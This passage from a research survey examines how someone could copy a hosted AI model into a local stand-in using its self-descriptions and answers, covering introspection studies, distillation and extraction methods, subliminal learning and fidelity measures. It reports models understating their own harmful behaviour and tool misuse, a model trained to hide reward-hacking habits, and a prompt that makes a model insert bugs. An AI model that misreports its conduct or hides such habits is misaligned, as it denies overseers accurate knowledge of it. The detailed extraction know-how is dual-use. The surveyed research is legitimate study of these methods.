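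The model trained on risky choices described itself as risk-seeking in 100% of its answers. The coding model described its code as insecure in 85% of its answers. In the word game, the models' answers pointed to the secret word 66% of the time when the word was "ring" and 56% of the time when it was "spring".

Bozoukov and colleagues got nearly the same rates just by adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the hidden vector at one layer. The model's behaviour and its self-description may therefore both come from the same simple shift. The shift was also specific to its subject, since a steering vector from the risk experiment made a model call its code insecure in only about 20% of answers.

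Some self-reports are more precise. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using random weights for the attributes of each option. The models could then state those weights fairly accurately without seeing their own choices. Singh and colleagues note that the models could be drawing on stored knowledge rather than monitoring a decision as they make it, but stored knowledge would be just as useful to someone copying the model.

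In the risk experiment, though, the questions were about the habit itself. In one prompt, the model was told that it had been fine-tuned to choose between lotteries in a particular way and was asked what that way was. An outsider who doesn't already suspect a habit has to ask more general questions.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to have odd habits, such as introducing errors only when asked to fix spelling. They then asked the models general questions, such as "Are there any unusual characteristics you display only for certain types of prompts?" The models named their habits less than 10% of the time, and the largest, with 14 billion weights, did no better than the smallest. The researchers then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make models report such habits, and the largest model's rate reached 77.3%.

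Developers can also train a model not to disclose its habits. Shenoy and colleagues tested a Llama model with 52 known habits that exploited flaws in an automated scoring system. Its training had discouraged it from disclosing them. Its answers to 100 general questions revealed two of the habits without the adapter and 16 with it.

An outsider can't attach an adapter to a hosted model, so the rates without one are closer to what she should expect. Ordinary habits, such as frequent use of bullet points, might be easier for a model to report than the strange ones in these experiments.

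### Comparing self-descriptions with conduct

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models 300 questionnaire items about ordinary habits, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times. He separately collected 2,500 of the models' replies to everyday prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of them.

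The models' self-descriptions hardly changed from one run to the next, but their average correlation with the human ratings was only 0.09, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Disagreement among people about the replies doesn't fully explain this, since the human ratings had an average correlation of 0.51 with those of three AI judges.

The clearest mismatch was in caution. Human raters and AI judges largely agreed about which models were cautious (a correlation of 0.63), but the models' own descriptions had a correlation of −0.14 with the human ratings. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less cautious than average, while people rated it as much more cautious. Wordiness had the highest correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings, at 0.40, though with so few models even this could be due to chance. Self-described wordiness had a correlation of only 0.12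 with the actual number of words in a model's replies.

Checking a self-description with another language model can be misleading. On responsiveness (roughly, how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the request), the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A copier who relied on an AI judge might think the target had described itself fairly accurately when human readers would disagree.

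The mismatch also appears with human personality traits. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), the traits that small and medium-sized models reported matched their behaviour about as often as expected by chance, and the traits that larger models reported matched only sporadically.

Blandfort and Pawar asked whether self-descriptions contain anything specific to the model that gives them. They used nine behavioural tests and 12 models. One test, for example, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, separately for each academic subject. They then compared several ways of predicting these rates:

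| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answers about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answers about AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model's answers about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answers about AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
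| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The exact test questions helped, but asking the model about itself didn't. Blandfort and Pawar think models have learned a general picture of AI assistants, mostly from text about such assistants, and apply it to themselves.

The low correlations might mean only that models behave alike and have nothing individual to report. To check, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the measurable variation in a model's behaviour was its own:

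$$\text{model-specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the other models, and $c$ is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given the measurement noise. If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is 0.6 and $c$ is 0.9, the share is 0.56. The share was only about 0.04 for a test of which subjects models find difficult, but up to about 0.97 for tests of whether agents break a policy while carrying out a task. In one of the policy tests, much of the model's behaviour was individual to it, but its own account had no predictive value (0.01), and neither did other models' behaviour (−0.09).

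Models also described themselves too favourably. They predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On PropensityBench, a test of whether models misuse tools under pressure, they underestimated their measured rate of misuse by 42 points.

Larger models weren't clearly better at describing their own behaviour. On the four tests suited to the comparison, the self-reports of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro correlated with behaviour only 0.02 more strongly than those of the smaller models, though the estimate is uncertain enough that a modest improvement is possible. Training a model on records of its own behaviour helped with the kind of prediction it had practised, but also changed how it behaved, so the model was partly describing its earlier behaviour.

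The last number in the table is probably the most useful one for a copier. Much of the target's behaviour is common to AI assistants, so an ordinary open-weight assistant is likely to share it before any copying begins. The copier needs to learn the behaviour that isn't shared, and self-descriptions given without the test questions added no detectable information about it.

### Using the answers without believing them

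A model's answers about itself can also help to predict its mistakes, whether or not those answers are true. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, gave a model a task, recorded its answer and then asked it about 50 simple questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" They didn't check whether the replies were true. They recorded only the probability of "yes":

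$$z_j = P(\text{yes} \mid x, a, q_j)$$

Here $x$ is the task, $a$ is the model's answer and $q_j$ is one of the follow-up questions. The probabilities and a few other confidence measures form a list of numbers that represents the model's state on that task. Sam and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to these lists, using tasks where they already knew whether the model had answered correctly. The classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results.

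The classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. On factual questions from Natural Questions, a public test set, it scored 0.95 for Llama 3 70B but only 0.68 for GPT-4o-mini. For GPT-4o-mini, checking whether repeated answers agreed did slightly better, at 0.70. The follow-up questions were more useful on school mathematics, where the classifier scored 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini and the agreement check scored 0.50.

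The same lists distinguished GPT-4o-mini from three other models almost perfectly, with a score of 0.998. They also showed, without error in that test, whether a hidden system prompt had told GPT-4o-mini to put bugs in its code. A harmless prompt to be helpful and cautious barely changed the lists.

Sam and colleagues then replaced the questions with unrelated text. The resulting probabilities still helped predict which answers were correct, though usually less well. The method therefore works much like fingerprinting, and its success doesn't show that the model can judge its own answers.

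The method is simplest with an API that returns the probabilities of the most likely tokens. If the API returns only text, an outsider has to estimate them by asking each question repeatedly. In a test with GPT-3.5, estimating the probabilities from samples lowered the score by less than 0.02. But repetition is expensive, since asking 50 questions about each of 1,000 tasks, ten times each, takes 500,000 replies. The outsider also needs the right answers to the tasks to train the classifier.

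A copier could use the result to find tasks on which the target is probably wrong. The result wouldn't identify which wrong answer the target gives, but she already collected that answer in the first step. She might also be able to compare the target's list of probabilities with her stand-in's to see where they differ, although Sam and colleagues didn't test this.

### What a description leaves out

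A model's self-description is most likely to be right about things its developer writes down for it to learn, such as its name, its role and the rules it is supposed to follow. But even the name can be false, and the rules cover only the clear cases. If a model says it doesn't give medical doses, a copy with the same rule would also refuse to recommend a dose of morphine. But if a user asks what the label on a packet of aspirin means, one model might answer and the other refuse. Someone copying the model has to see how the original answers such borderline questions.

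Tone is easier to learn, because the description is itself a sample of the target model's writing. Its length, formatting and hedges are visible whether or not its claims are true. Contreras's results are a good reason to distrust the claims themselves, such as when a model describes itself as cautious or brief.

A model's description of itself leaves out most of its mistakes. The target in the earlier quiz answered that Sydney was the capital of Australia. If it could list this as a mistake, it would probably have answered Canberra. It might express doubt about the question, but a copier couldn't infer from that doubt that it would answer Sydney. A self-description doesn't transfer skills either, since a stand-in that learns to claim it can solve differential equations still can't solve them.

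Rare behaviour is perhaps the hardest to learn about by asking. Suppose the target gives in to some kind of pressure once in 1,000 conversations. It will probably say that it never does, since models understate even common harmful behaviour. The copier would have to apply that pressure in about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

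## How would a local stand-in be trained from the answers?

Someone who has questioned a hosted model about itself needs an existing local model to turn into a stand-in. She can put the hosted model's description of itself in the local model's system prompt, or train the local model on the questions and answers. She can also train it on statements such as "this assistant keeps its answers short" and hope that it starts giving short answers.

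### The starting model

Zhao and colleagues list three options for the training stage: fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, distilling the target into a more compact one, and training from scratch. Training from scratch won't work with a file this small, because pretraining uses trillions of tokens. Almost all of the stand-in's abilities therefore have to come from the starting model.

Much of a stand-in's ability can come from its own earlier training. In *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained Llama3-8B on GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to just 16 Czech-to-English translation prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning more than doubled its score for matching words in a reference translation, from 0.255 to 0.535. Sixteen examples are too few to learn Czech from, so Llama must have known most of it already. The examples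 probably taught it to output a plain translation in the expected form.

Most of the experiments below train an adapter instead of changing all the weights. The usual method, LoRA, leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

The rank $r$ sets how thin $B$ and $A$ are, and $\alpha$ scales the change. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, $W_0$ has about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536. Training therefore needs much less memory, and the stand-in keeps most of the starting model's knowledge.

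### Putting the description in the system prompt

A system prompt is the easiest option because it requires no training and can be changed in seconds. It can give the stand-in the target's name, tone and stated rules. In the persona experiment described earlier, GPT-4o with the character's system prompt and no additional training closely resembled the original.

Fine-tuning can teach a model a skill that a system prompt barely improves. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tried to give Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B two skills through its system prompt. One was counting how often a letter occurs in a list of about a dozen words. The best instruction, which told the model to scan the text one character at a time and keep a tally, raised accuracy from 27.3% to 29.8%. Fine-tuning the same model on 39,600 solved examples raised it to 97.6%.

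The other skill was predicting the outputs of a tiny neural network with 420 randomly chosen weights. Even when the prompt described the network's exact architecture, the model's average error was more than twice what it would have got by always giving the average answer. The description left out the weights, which the outputs depend on, and a hosted model's account of itself likewise leaves out its billions of weights.

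A long system prompt also takes up part of the stand-in's context in every conversation. Context distillation avoids this. In the version that *Distill to Detect* (2026) uses, the teacher is the starting model with the system prompt, and the student is the same model without it. The student generates answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. It then behaves roughly as if it had read the prompt, but it can't learn anything about the target that the prompt didn't contain.

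### Training on questions and answers

*SODA* (2026) describes fine-tuning on the teacher's text as the standard method when an API returns only text. For prompts $x_i$ and answers $y_i$, training minimises

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_i \sum_j \log P_\theta\big(y_{i,j} \mid x_i,\, y_{i,<j}\big)$$

$y_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th token of the answer, $y_{i,<j}$ is everything before it, and $P_\theta$ is the probability the stand-in assigns to a token with its current weights $\theta$. The sum leaves out the prompt's tokens, so the stand-in isn't trained to generate questions like "Who made you?", only the answers to them.

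If the API returns the target's probabilities $p_M$, the copier can use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token $v$:

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \sum_i \sum_j \sum_v p_M(v \mid x_i, y_{i,<j}) \, \log \frac{p_M(v \mid x_i, y_{i,<j})}{P_\theta(v \mid x_i, y_{i,<j})}$$

The KL loss is zero when the stand-in's probabilities match the target's everywhere. To see what the target's probabilities add, suppose the prompt "The capital of Australia is" has only three possible continuations. At each training step, the loss pushes the stand-in's logits up or down. For the text loss, the push on a token's logit is 1 minus the stand-in's probability for that token if the target produced it, and 0 minus that probability otherwise. For the KL loss, the push is the target's probability for the token minus the stand-in's.

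| Next token | Target's probability | Stand-in's probability | Push if the text says "Canberra" | Push with all the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.40 | +0.30 |
| Sydney | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Melbourne | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.28 |

The stand-in's probability for "Sydney" is already close to the target's, so training on the target's probabilities barely changes it. Training on the single word "Canberra" pushes it down five times as hard. Occasionally the target will answer "Sydney", which pushes it up by 0.90. Over many repetitions of the prompt, the pushes from text average out to those in the last column, so text is noisier than probabilities but not misleading.

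How much access to the teacher's probabilities matters depends on what the copier wants. Dubiński and colleagues trained students on number sequences from a teacher with a hidden habit of answering in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. When they trained with the probabilities, 90,000 sequences were enough to pass on part of the habit, but with text alone they used 4.5 million. When Liang and colleagues trained on 64 questions about everyday physical situations, access to probabilities made no difference to accuracy. The useful information in that test was mostly in the answer itself, while the French habit appeared only in slight shifts in the probabilities of different numbers.

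### Correcting the stand-in's own answers

Fine-tuning on the target's answers has another weakness. During training, the stand-in always continues text that the target wrote. Once it runs by itself, it continues its own text, and an early mistake can lead it to produce text unlike anything in the training data.

On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the answers and the teacher score them. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, use a version in which the teacher provides its probabilities at every position of the student's text. The loss is the reverse KL divergence, which mainly penalises the student for tokens to which the teacher gives low probability. A text-only API can't provide these probabilities. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats their absence as the central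 difficulty of copying a closed model.

Liang and colleagues designed LoRD (Locality Reinforced Distillation) to get a similar signal from text. It borrows from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the better ones more likely. A developer can pay people to judge which answers are better. LoRD infers it from how the stand-in itself changes during training:

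1. The stand-in writes two answers to a prompt that the target has already answered.
2. After further training, the program checks how much the probability of each answer has changed.
3. It treats the answer whose probability rose more as the better one, $y^+$, and the other as the worse one, $y^-$.
4. If $y^+$ doesn't reach a set threshold, as often happens early on, the program uses the target's answer $y_M$ in its place.

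Suppose the target translates a sentence as "The meeting has been moved to Friday", and the stand-in writes "They moved the meeting to Friday" and "The meeting is about Friday". If training towards the target's sentence raises the logarithm of the first answer's probability by 0.6 and that of the second by 0.1, LoRD prefers the first, although the target never wrote it. The loss for each prompt is built from

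$$\log \frac{P_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{P_\theta(y^+ \mid x)} + \text{clip}\left(\log \frac{P_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{P_\theta(y_M \mid x)}\right)$$

The first term makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The second does the same for the target's answer, within limits. Without the second term, the stand-in would soon learn only from its own judgments.

Liang and colleagues argue that LoRD needs fewer queries than ordinary fine-tuning. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, prompts of $N_Q$ tokens and answers of $N_R$ tokens, covering every combination with ordinary fine-tuning would take on the order of $V^{N_Q} \cdot V^{N_R}$ queries. They estimate $V^{N_Q} \cdot C$ for LoRD, where $C$ is a constant that depends on the stand-in, because the stand-in explores possible answers by itself. This reduces only the part of the count that comes from answers. $V^{N_Q}$ is still far too many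 prompts to send, so LoRD can't reveal how the target would respond to kinds of prompt that nobody sent. In practice, LoRD did a little better than ordinary fine-tuning on translation and about the same on summarisation.

Later methods replace LoRD's indirect comparison with a trained judge. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, train a second model, the discriminator, to tell the target's answers from the stand-in's. If $D$ is the score it gives an answer, the probability it assigns to the correct identification is

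$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(D(y_M) - D(y_S))}}$$

where $y_S$ is the stand-in's answer. A difference of 2 gives a probability of 0.88. The stand-in is rewarded for high scores, so it learns to write answers that the discriminator takes for the target's, while the discriminator keeps learning to catch it. *SODA* notes that both need a round of ordinary training before this contest begins.

The discriminator can only learn from the failures in its training data. *Persistent Negatives* therefore trains it on the stand-in's earlier answers as well as its latest ones, but updates the stand-in using only the latest.

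A copier could apply any of these methods to self-descriptions, although no one appears to have published a test of this. A discriminator trained on self-descriptions would reward the stand-in only for describing itself the way the target describes itself.

### Training on statements about behaviour

Suppose the target says that it always gives metric units. The copier could train the stand-in on text that describes it the same way ("The assistant uses metric units"), without including any answers that use them. This works only if training on the description makes the stand-in use metric units in its own answers.

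In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested this with seven fictitious chatbots, each with its own habit, such as giving a country's international calling code or replying with the opposite of an adjective. They fine-tuned models on descriptions such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and then asked an ordinary question in English, addressed to Pangolin. Neither the training data nor the prompt contained an example of Pangolin's behaviour. Berglund and colleagues call this out-of-context reasoning, because the model has to use information from its training that isn't in the prompt.

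After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the largest GPT-3 model behaved as described in at most 6% of tests, compared with 2% before training. The researchers think this difference was noise. With 300 paraphrases of each description instead, the rate rose to 17%. Larger models did better.

A harder version left out the chatbot's name and referred only to the company that made it. The model then had to combine the facts that Latent AI makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. The best model succeeded 9% of the time. Success varied across tasks, and with one prompt GPT-3 answered in German in most cases.

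The models learned to repeat a description much more easily than they learned to act on it. Even the smallest could learn to state a chatbot's task almost perfectly. If a copier tests her stand-in by asking about its habits, it could therefore describe the right habits without having any of them.

These models are old, and none had been trained to follow instructions, so a modern assistant might do better. The habits were also easy, since GPT-3 could already write German. A description of an unfamiliar skill would be harder to act on.

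In another experiment, a description prepared models for later training. Berglund and colleagues gave a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model a reward of up to 1 for positive film reviews and a bonus of 10 for writing them in German. The prompt was in English and didn't mention German. Models already trained on text about Pangolin wrote 88% of their reviews in German after 500 training steps. Models whose training data left out Pangolin never learned to earn the bonus. A self-description that hardly changes the stand-in at first might similarly make a behaviour easier to teach with a few real examples, though nobody seems to have tested this on a copy of a hosted model.

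Later research has found more ways in which narrow training affects a model's wider behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that Treutlein and colleagues trained models on separate clues about a hidden concept, and the models worked out the concept and applied it to new tasks. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to behave as if it lived in the nineteenth century. This second finding favours collecting the target's ordinary answers, because the bird names were examples of behaviour rather than descriptions of it.

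Tang and colleagues provide more recent evidence that descriptions alone can change a simple preference. They had a Qwen model write documents presenting the bear as people's favourite animal. After training on these documents, a small model, Pythia-160M, became more likely to name the bear as its favourite. First-person statements produced a stronger preference than third-person ones. This is mildly encouraging for someone training a stand-in on a model's first-person answers, but a favourite animal is far simpler than a pattern of refusals.

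A system prompt is probably the better choice for habits that the starting model can already carry out, because it puts the description in the stand-in's context for every answer. If the copier wants the habit in the weights, she can then use context distillation. She needs examples to copy skills and mistakes.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Training on a model's answers can also pass on traits that a reader wouldn't find in them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell the teacher model in a system prompt that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and train a student model on the rest. The student then answers "cat" more often than before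 when asked for its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for example, the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model. Their explanation depends on the shared starting weights. A simplified version runs as follows. Let the student have the starting weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher have the weights $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is a small change that contains the trait. For small changes, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to each weight. One training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

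$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta^{\top}\Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction or at a right angle to it. The calculation doesn't depend on what the outputs are about, so training on lists of numbers can work. If the student started from different weights, its $J$ would be different and the argument would no longer apply.

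Dubiński and colleagues showed that skills can pass this way too. They trained a Qwen model to count letters, then had it answer 11,000 general instructions unrelated to counting or spelling. They trained a fresh copy of the same Qwen model only on the text of those answers, and its letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. When they restricted the adapters in both models to one part of the network, the copy reached 59.8%. A control trained on an ordinary Qwen model's answers scored 26.6%. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano scored 9.8% before training on the Qwen teacher's answers and 9.5% after.

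Training on text alone has limits even when the student and teacher models match. The student trained on text learned to answer with four numbers but couldn't predict the small random network's outputs at all. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities learned part of the task.

Whether a shared starting model is strictly necessary is disputed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Tang and colleagues did find some between unrelated models. They trained thousands of students on number sequences and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than every control student:

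| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting model isn't essential, but it makes a very large difference to an outsider who gets only the teacher's text. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for students that shared the teacher's starting model.

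This gives a copier a reason to identify the target's family correctly. If a service runs a fine-tuned Llama model and she starts from the same Llama model, training on the service's answers might give her stand-in some of what the fine-tuning added, even on subjects the answers don't mention. In principle, this also applies to self-descriptions, since the target produced them too. If she starts from a Qwen model because the service's answers wrongly named Qwen, she will probably lose most of this benefit.

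Even a model from the right family may not be close enough. Tang and colleagues found that changing only the order of the training data reduced the median increase from 35.3 points to 6.0. Developers of closed models such as Claude don't publish their base models, so no exact match is available. The advantage is most plausible for a service built on an open-weight model.

Subliminal learning may also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on the adapter's rank and the system prompt, and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. After training under Qwen's default prompt, one student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers under that prompt but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, close to its 8.9% before training. Tang and colleagues dispute that the effect requires adapters, because they obtained it while training all the weights of Pythia-160M. That model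 is tiny by current standards, and nobody has shown that subliminal learning adds much to a copy of a large hosted model.

### How much material self-descriptions provide

Suppose the copier collects 2,000 self-descriptions with an average length of 150 tokens. That gives her 300,000 tokens, roughly the length of two or three novels. Anthropic has alleged extraction from Claude on the scale of 16 million exchanges. At an assumed 1,000 tokens each, those would contain 16 billion tokens:

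$$\frac{16{,}000{,}000 \times 1{,}000}{2{,}000 \times 150} \approx 53{,}000$$

Computing power doesn't limit her. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so one pass over 300,000 tokens with an 8-billion-weight model needs about $1.4 \times 10^{16}$ operations, which a modern data-centre chip can do in about a minute.

The difference in information is probably larger than the difference in token counts, because many of the 2,000 answers would be near duplicates. Spark gave every identity question the same introduction. If the copier asks 20 questions 100 times each, she learns how the target's wording varies on those 20 questions. Paraphrases have some value, as Berglund and colleagues found, but they only make the same facts easier to learn.

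The 2,000 examples would leave out most kinds of prompt. None would show the target correcting a program, translating a letter or deciding whether a question about medicines is safe to answer.

A small number of examples can still be useful if the questions are well chosen. In *Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) limited themselves to 500 queries and clearly improved small models' accuracy on medical and financial questions. At 150 tokens each, 500 answers would come to only 75,000 tokens, a quarter of the self-description file.

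### Letting the target's answers choose the next question

Their method assumes the copier doesn't know in advance which subject the target specialises in. It starts with a few open-ended prompts and picks out the technical terms in the answers. It then asks the target to list only the terms specific to its field and keeps those that come up again. For each term, it writes four questions, about the term's definition, its types, its function and the larger whole it belongs to. For anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, the questions include what it is, what its major types are and which broader condition it is part of.

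The stand-in's own weaknesses determine the order of the questions. For each one waiting in the queue, the stand-in writes an answer $a$ of $n$ tokens, and the program calculates its perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(a) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(a_j \mid q,\, a_{<j})\right)$$

If the stand-in gave each token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2, and at 0.1 it would be 10. The program sends the target the question with the highest perplexity, on the assumption that the stand-in has learned least about it. Perplexity is only a rough guide, since a model can give a wrong answer a high probability.

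When the two models' answers differ too much in meaning, the program asks the target to explain the stand-in's error. It splits broad answers into parts and asks about each part separately. At regular intervals, it groups recent answers by topic and moves a question from the smallest group to the front of the queue, so that the search doesn't stay in one area of the subject.

Without the feedback step, accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 62.0% to 58.9%, and without the follow-up questions it fell to 59.1%. Removing the grouping by topic lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, little more than the variation between runs. On questions about monetary policy, removing the feedback made almost no difference. All the tests used short answers that a program could mark as right or wrong, so they don't show whether the method would copy long explanations or a conversational style.

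Compared with this, a fixed list of questions about the target itself wastes most of its queries. After the first few answers about the target's name and habits, further answers add little and don't show where the stand-in is weak. A self-description could still help at the start. If the target says it specialises in tax law, the copier can test that claim with her next question, and the answer will also be an example of the behaviour she wants to copy.

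## How close do such copies come to the original?

Suppose a copier trains a stand-in and finds that it answers 90% of the questions on a test correctly, exactly as many as the target. The copy may still be far from perfect. The two models could give the same answer to anything from 80% to 100% of the questions, depending on where their mistakes fall:

| The stand-in's mistakes, out of 100 questions | Both right | Same wrong answer | Agreement |
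|---|---|---|---|
| The target's ten questions, with the same wrong answers | 90 | 10 | 100% |
| The target's ten questions, with different wrong answers | 90 | 0 | 90% |
| Ten other questions | 80 | 0 | 80% |

If the target's accuracy is $a$ and the stand-in's is $b$, their agreement, or fidelity, $F$ has to lie between two limits:

$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; F \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|$$

If two unrelated models were each right 90% of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 81% of the questions, so they would agree on at least that many. An agreement of 81% is therefore no evidence of copying.

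### What each measure misses

Changes in individual answers can cancel out in a benchmark score. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared language models with their compressed versions. Even when accuracy was similar, some answers had changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. They call these changes flips, and recommend measuring them along with the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities.

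Agreement is hard to interpret when the target samples its answers. If the target answers "blue" 70% of the time and "green" 30%, a perfect copy would match it only 58% of the time, the same rate at which the target matches itself. A copy that always answered "blue" would match it 70% of the time. Comparing each model's most likely answer, or the probabilities themselves, avoids scoring the worse copy higher.

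Comparing probabilities can rank copies differently from counting matching answers. Suppose the target gives answer A a probability of 0.51 and answer B 0.49, while the stand-in gives A 0.49 and B 0.51. The KL divergence is only about 0.0008, but the most likely answer has changed. If the target instead gives A 0.95 and the stand-in gives it 0.70, the divergence is about 250 times as large, but the most likely answer is the same. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) explains such flips by the margin between answers, since a small change reverses more decisions when a model makes more of them by a narrow margin.

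The target can also score the stand-in's writing. *ResOPD* (2026) tracks the average negative log-probability that a teacher assigns to each token of its student's text. During one training run on mathematics, the average fell from about 0.46 to 0.36, so the typical probability of a token rose from 63% to 70%. A student could also improve this score by writing only predictable sentences. An outsider would need an API that scores text she supplies, so the measure is more useful in a laboratory.

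Human raters can compare complete answers, including their tone and usefulness, but their preferences don't measure how alike the answers are. If raters prefer the stand-in's answers to the target's, the two models must be giving different answers.

A copy may not match the original perfectly even when the copier has all of the target's training data and settings. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* cites a study in which the fidelity of such a copy never exceeded 93.4%. The remaining gap comes from randomness in the training of both models. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that student models trained on a teacher model's probabilities could make very different predictions from the teacher, even when they had the capacity to match it perfectly. Those experiments used image classifiers. A language model has many more possible answers, so a copy has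 more ways to differ from the original.

### Copies of a single skill

The best results come from copying one task. In *Model Leeching* (2023), Birch, Hackett and colleagues copied ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's ability to answer questions about a short passage. They spent $50 on queries to collect its answers to 76,130 questions from SQuAD, a public test, then used those answers to train RoBERTa Large, a much smaller model.

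The copy gave exactly the right answer 75% of the time and ChatGPT 74%, but the copy's answer matched ChatGPT's only 73% of the time. Two models with these accuracies could agree on anything from 49% to 99% of the questions. Exact matching is a strict test, since "1998" and "in 1998" count as different answers. The similarity between the two models' answers was 0.87 on a score that gives credit for shared words.

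Much of this agreement probably came from both models being good at the task. Birch and colleagues also trained models on SQuAD's own answers, without using ChatGPT. The copies matched ChatGPT more often than these models did, but by no more than 10.49%.

The researchers also tested whether the copy shared ChatGPT's weaknesses by adding a false sentence to each passage. One such sentence attributed a forecast about a rainforest to "Stark Industries", and both models gave the fictional company as the answer. Choosing the passages that worked best on the copy raised the rate of mistakes by 26% for the copy and 11% for ChatGPT, so the copy shared only some of its weaknesses with ChatGPT.

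A copy can outscore its target by differing from it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models*, copied three programming skills into models with at most 220 million weights. They scored outputs from 0 to 100 by their similarity to reference answers. At summarising code, the best copy scored 17.72, while the target scored 12.90, as a perfect copy would have. The target lost points because its summaries were longer than the references, one of which was "Patch a resource." The same small model scored 17.25 when trained on public examples instead of the target's answers, so copying added very little on this task.

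Copying made a much larger difference when the task was writing code from a description. The small model scored 1.40 before training, 11.53 after training on public examples, and 24.84 after training on the target's answers to the same prompts. The target scored 27.51. In translating Java code into C#, including worked examples in each query also raised the copy's score, from 36.31 to 72.19.

Liang and colleagues calculate the "fidelity" of their LoRD copies by dividing the copy's task score by the target's. This ratio doesn't measure how often the two models give the same answer, and it can be high without any copying. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the copy scored 78.5% and GPT-3.5-turbo 82.8%, a ratio of 0.95. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the Llama model scored 39.1% before it was trained to copy the target, which scored 41.4%,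 so the ratio was already 0.94. Training on the target's probabilities raised Llama's score to 46.3% and the ratio to 1.12, although no copy can agree with its target more than 100% of the time.

All these studies show that a cheap local model can come close to the performance of a much larger one on a narrow task. They provide much less evidence that the two models would give the same answers, and almost none about how the local model behaves outside that task.

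### Copies of a general assistant

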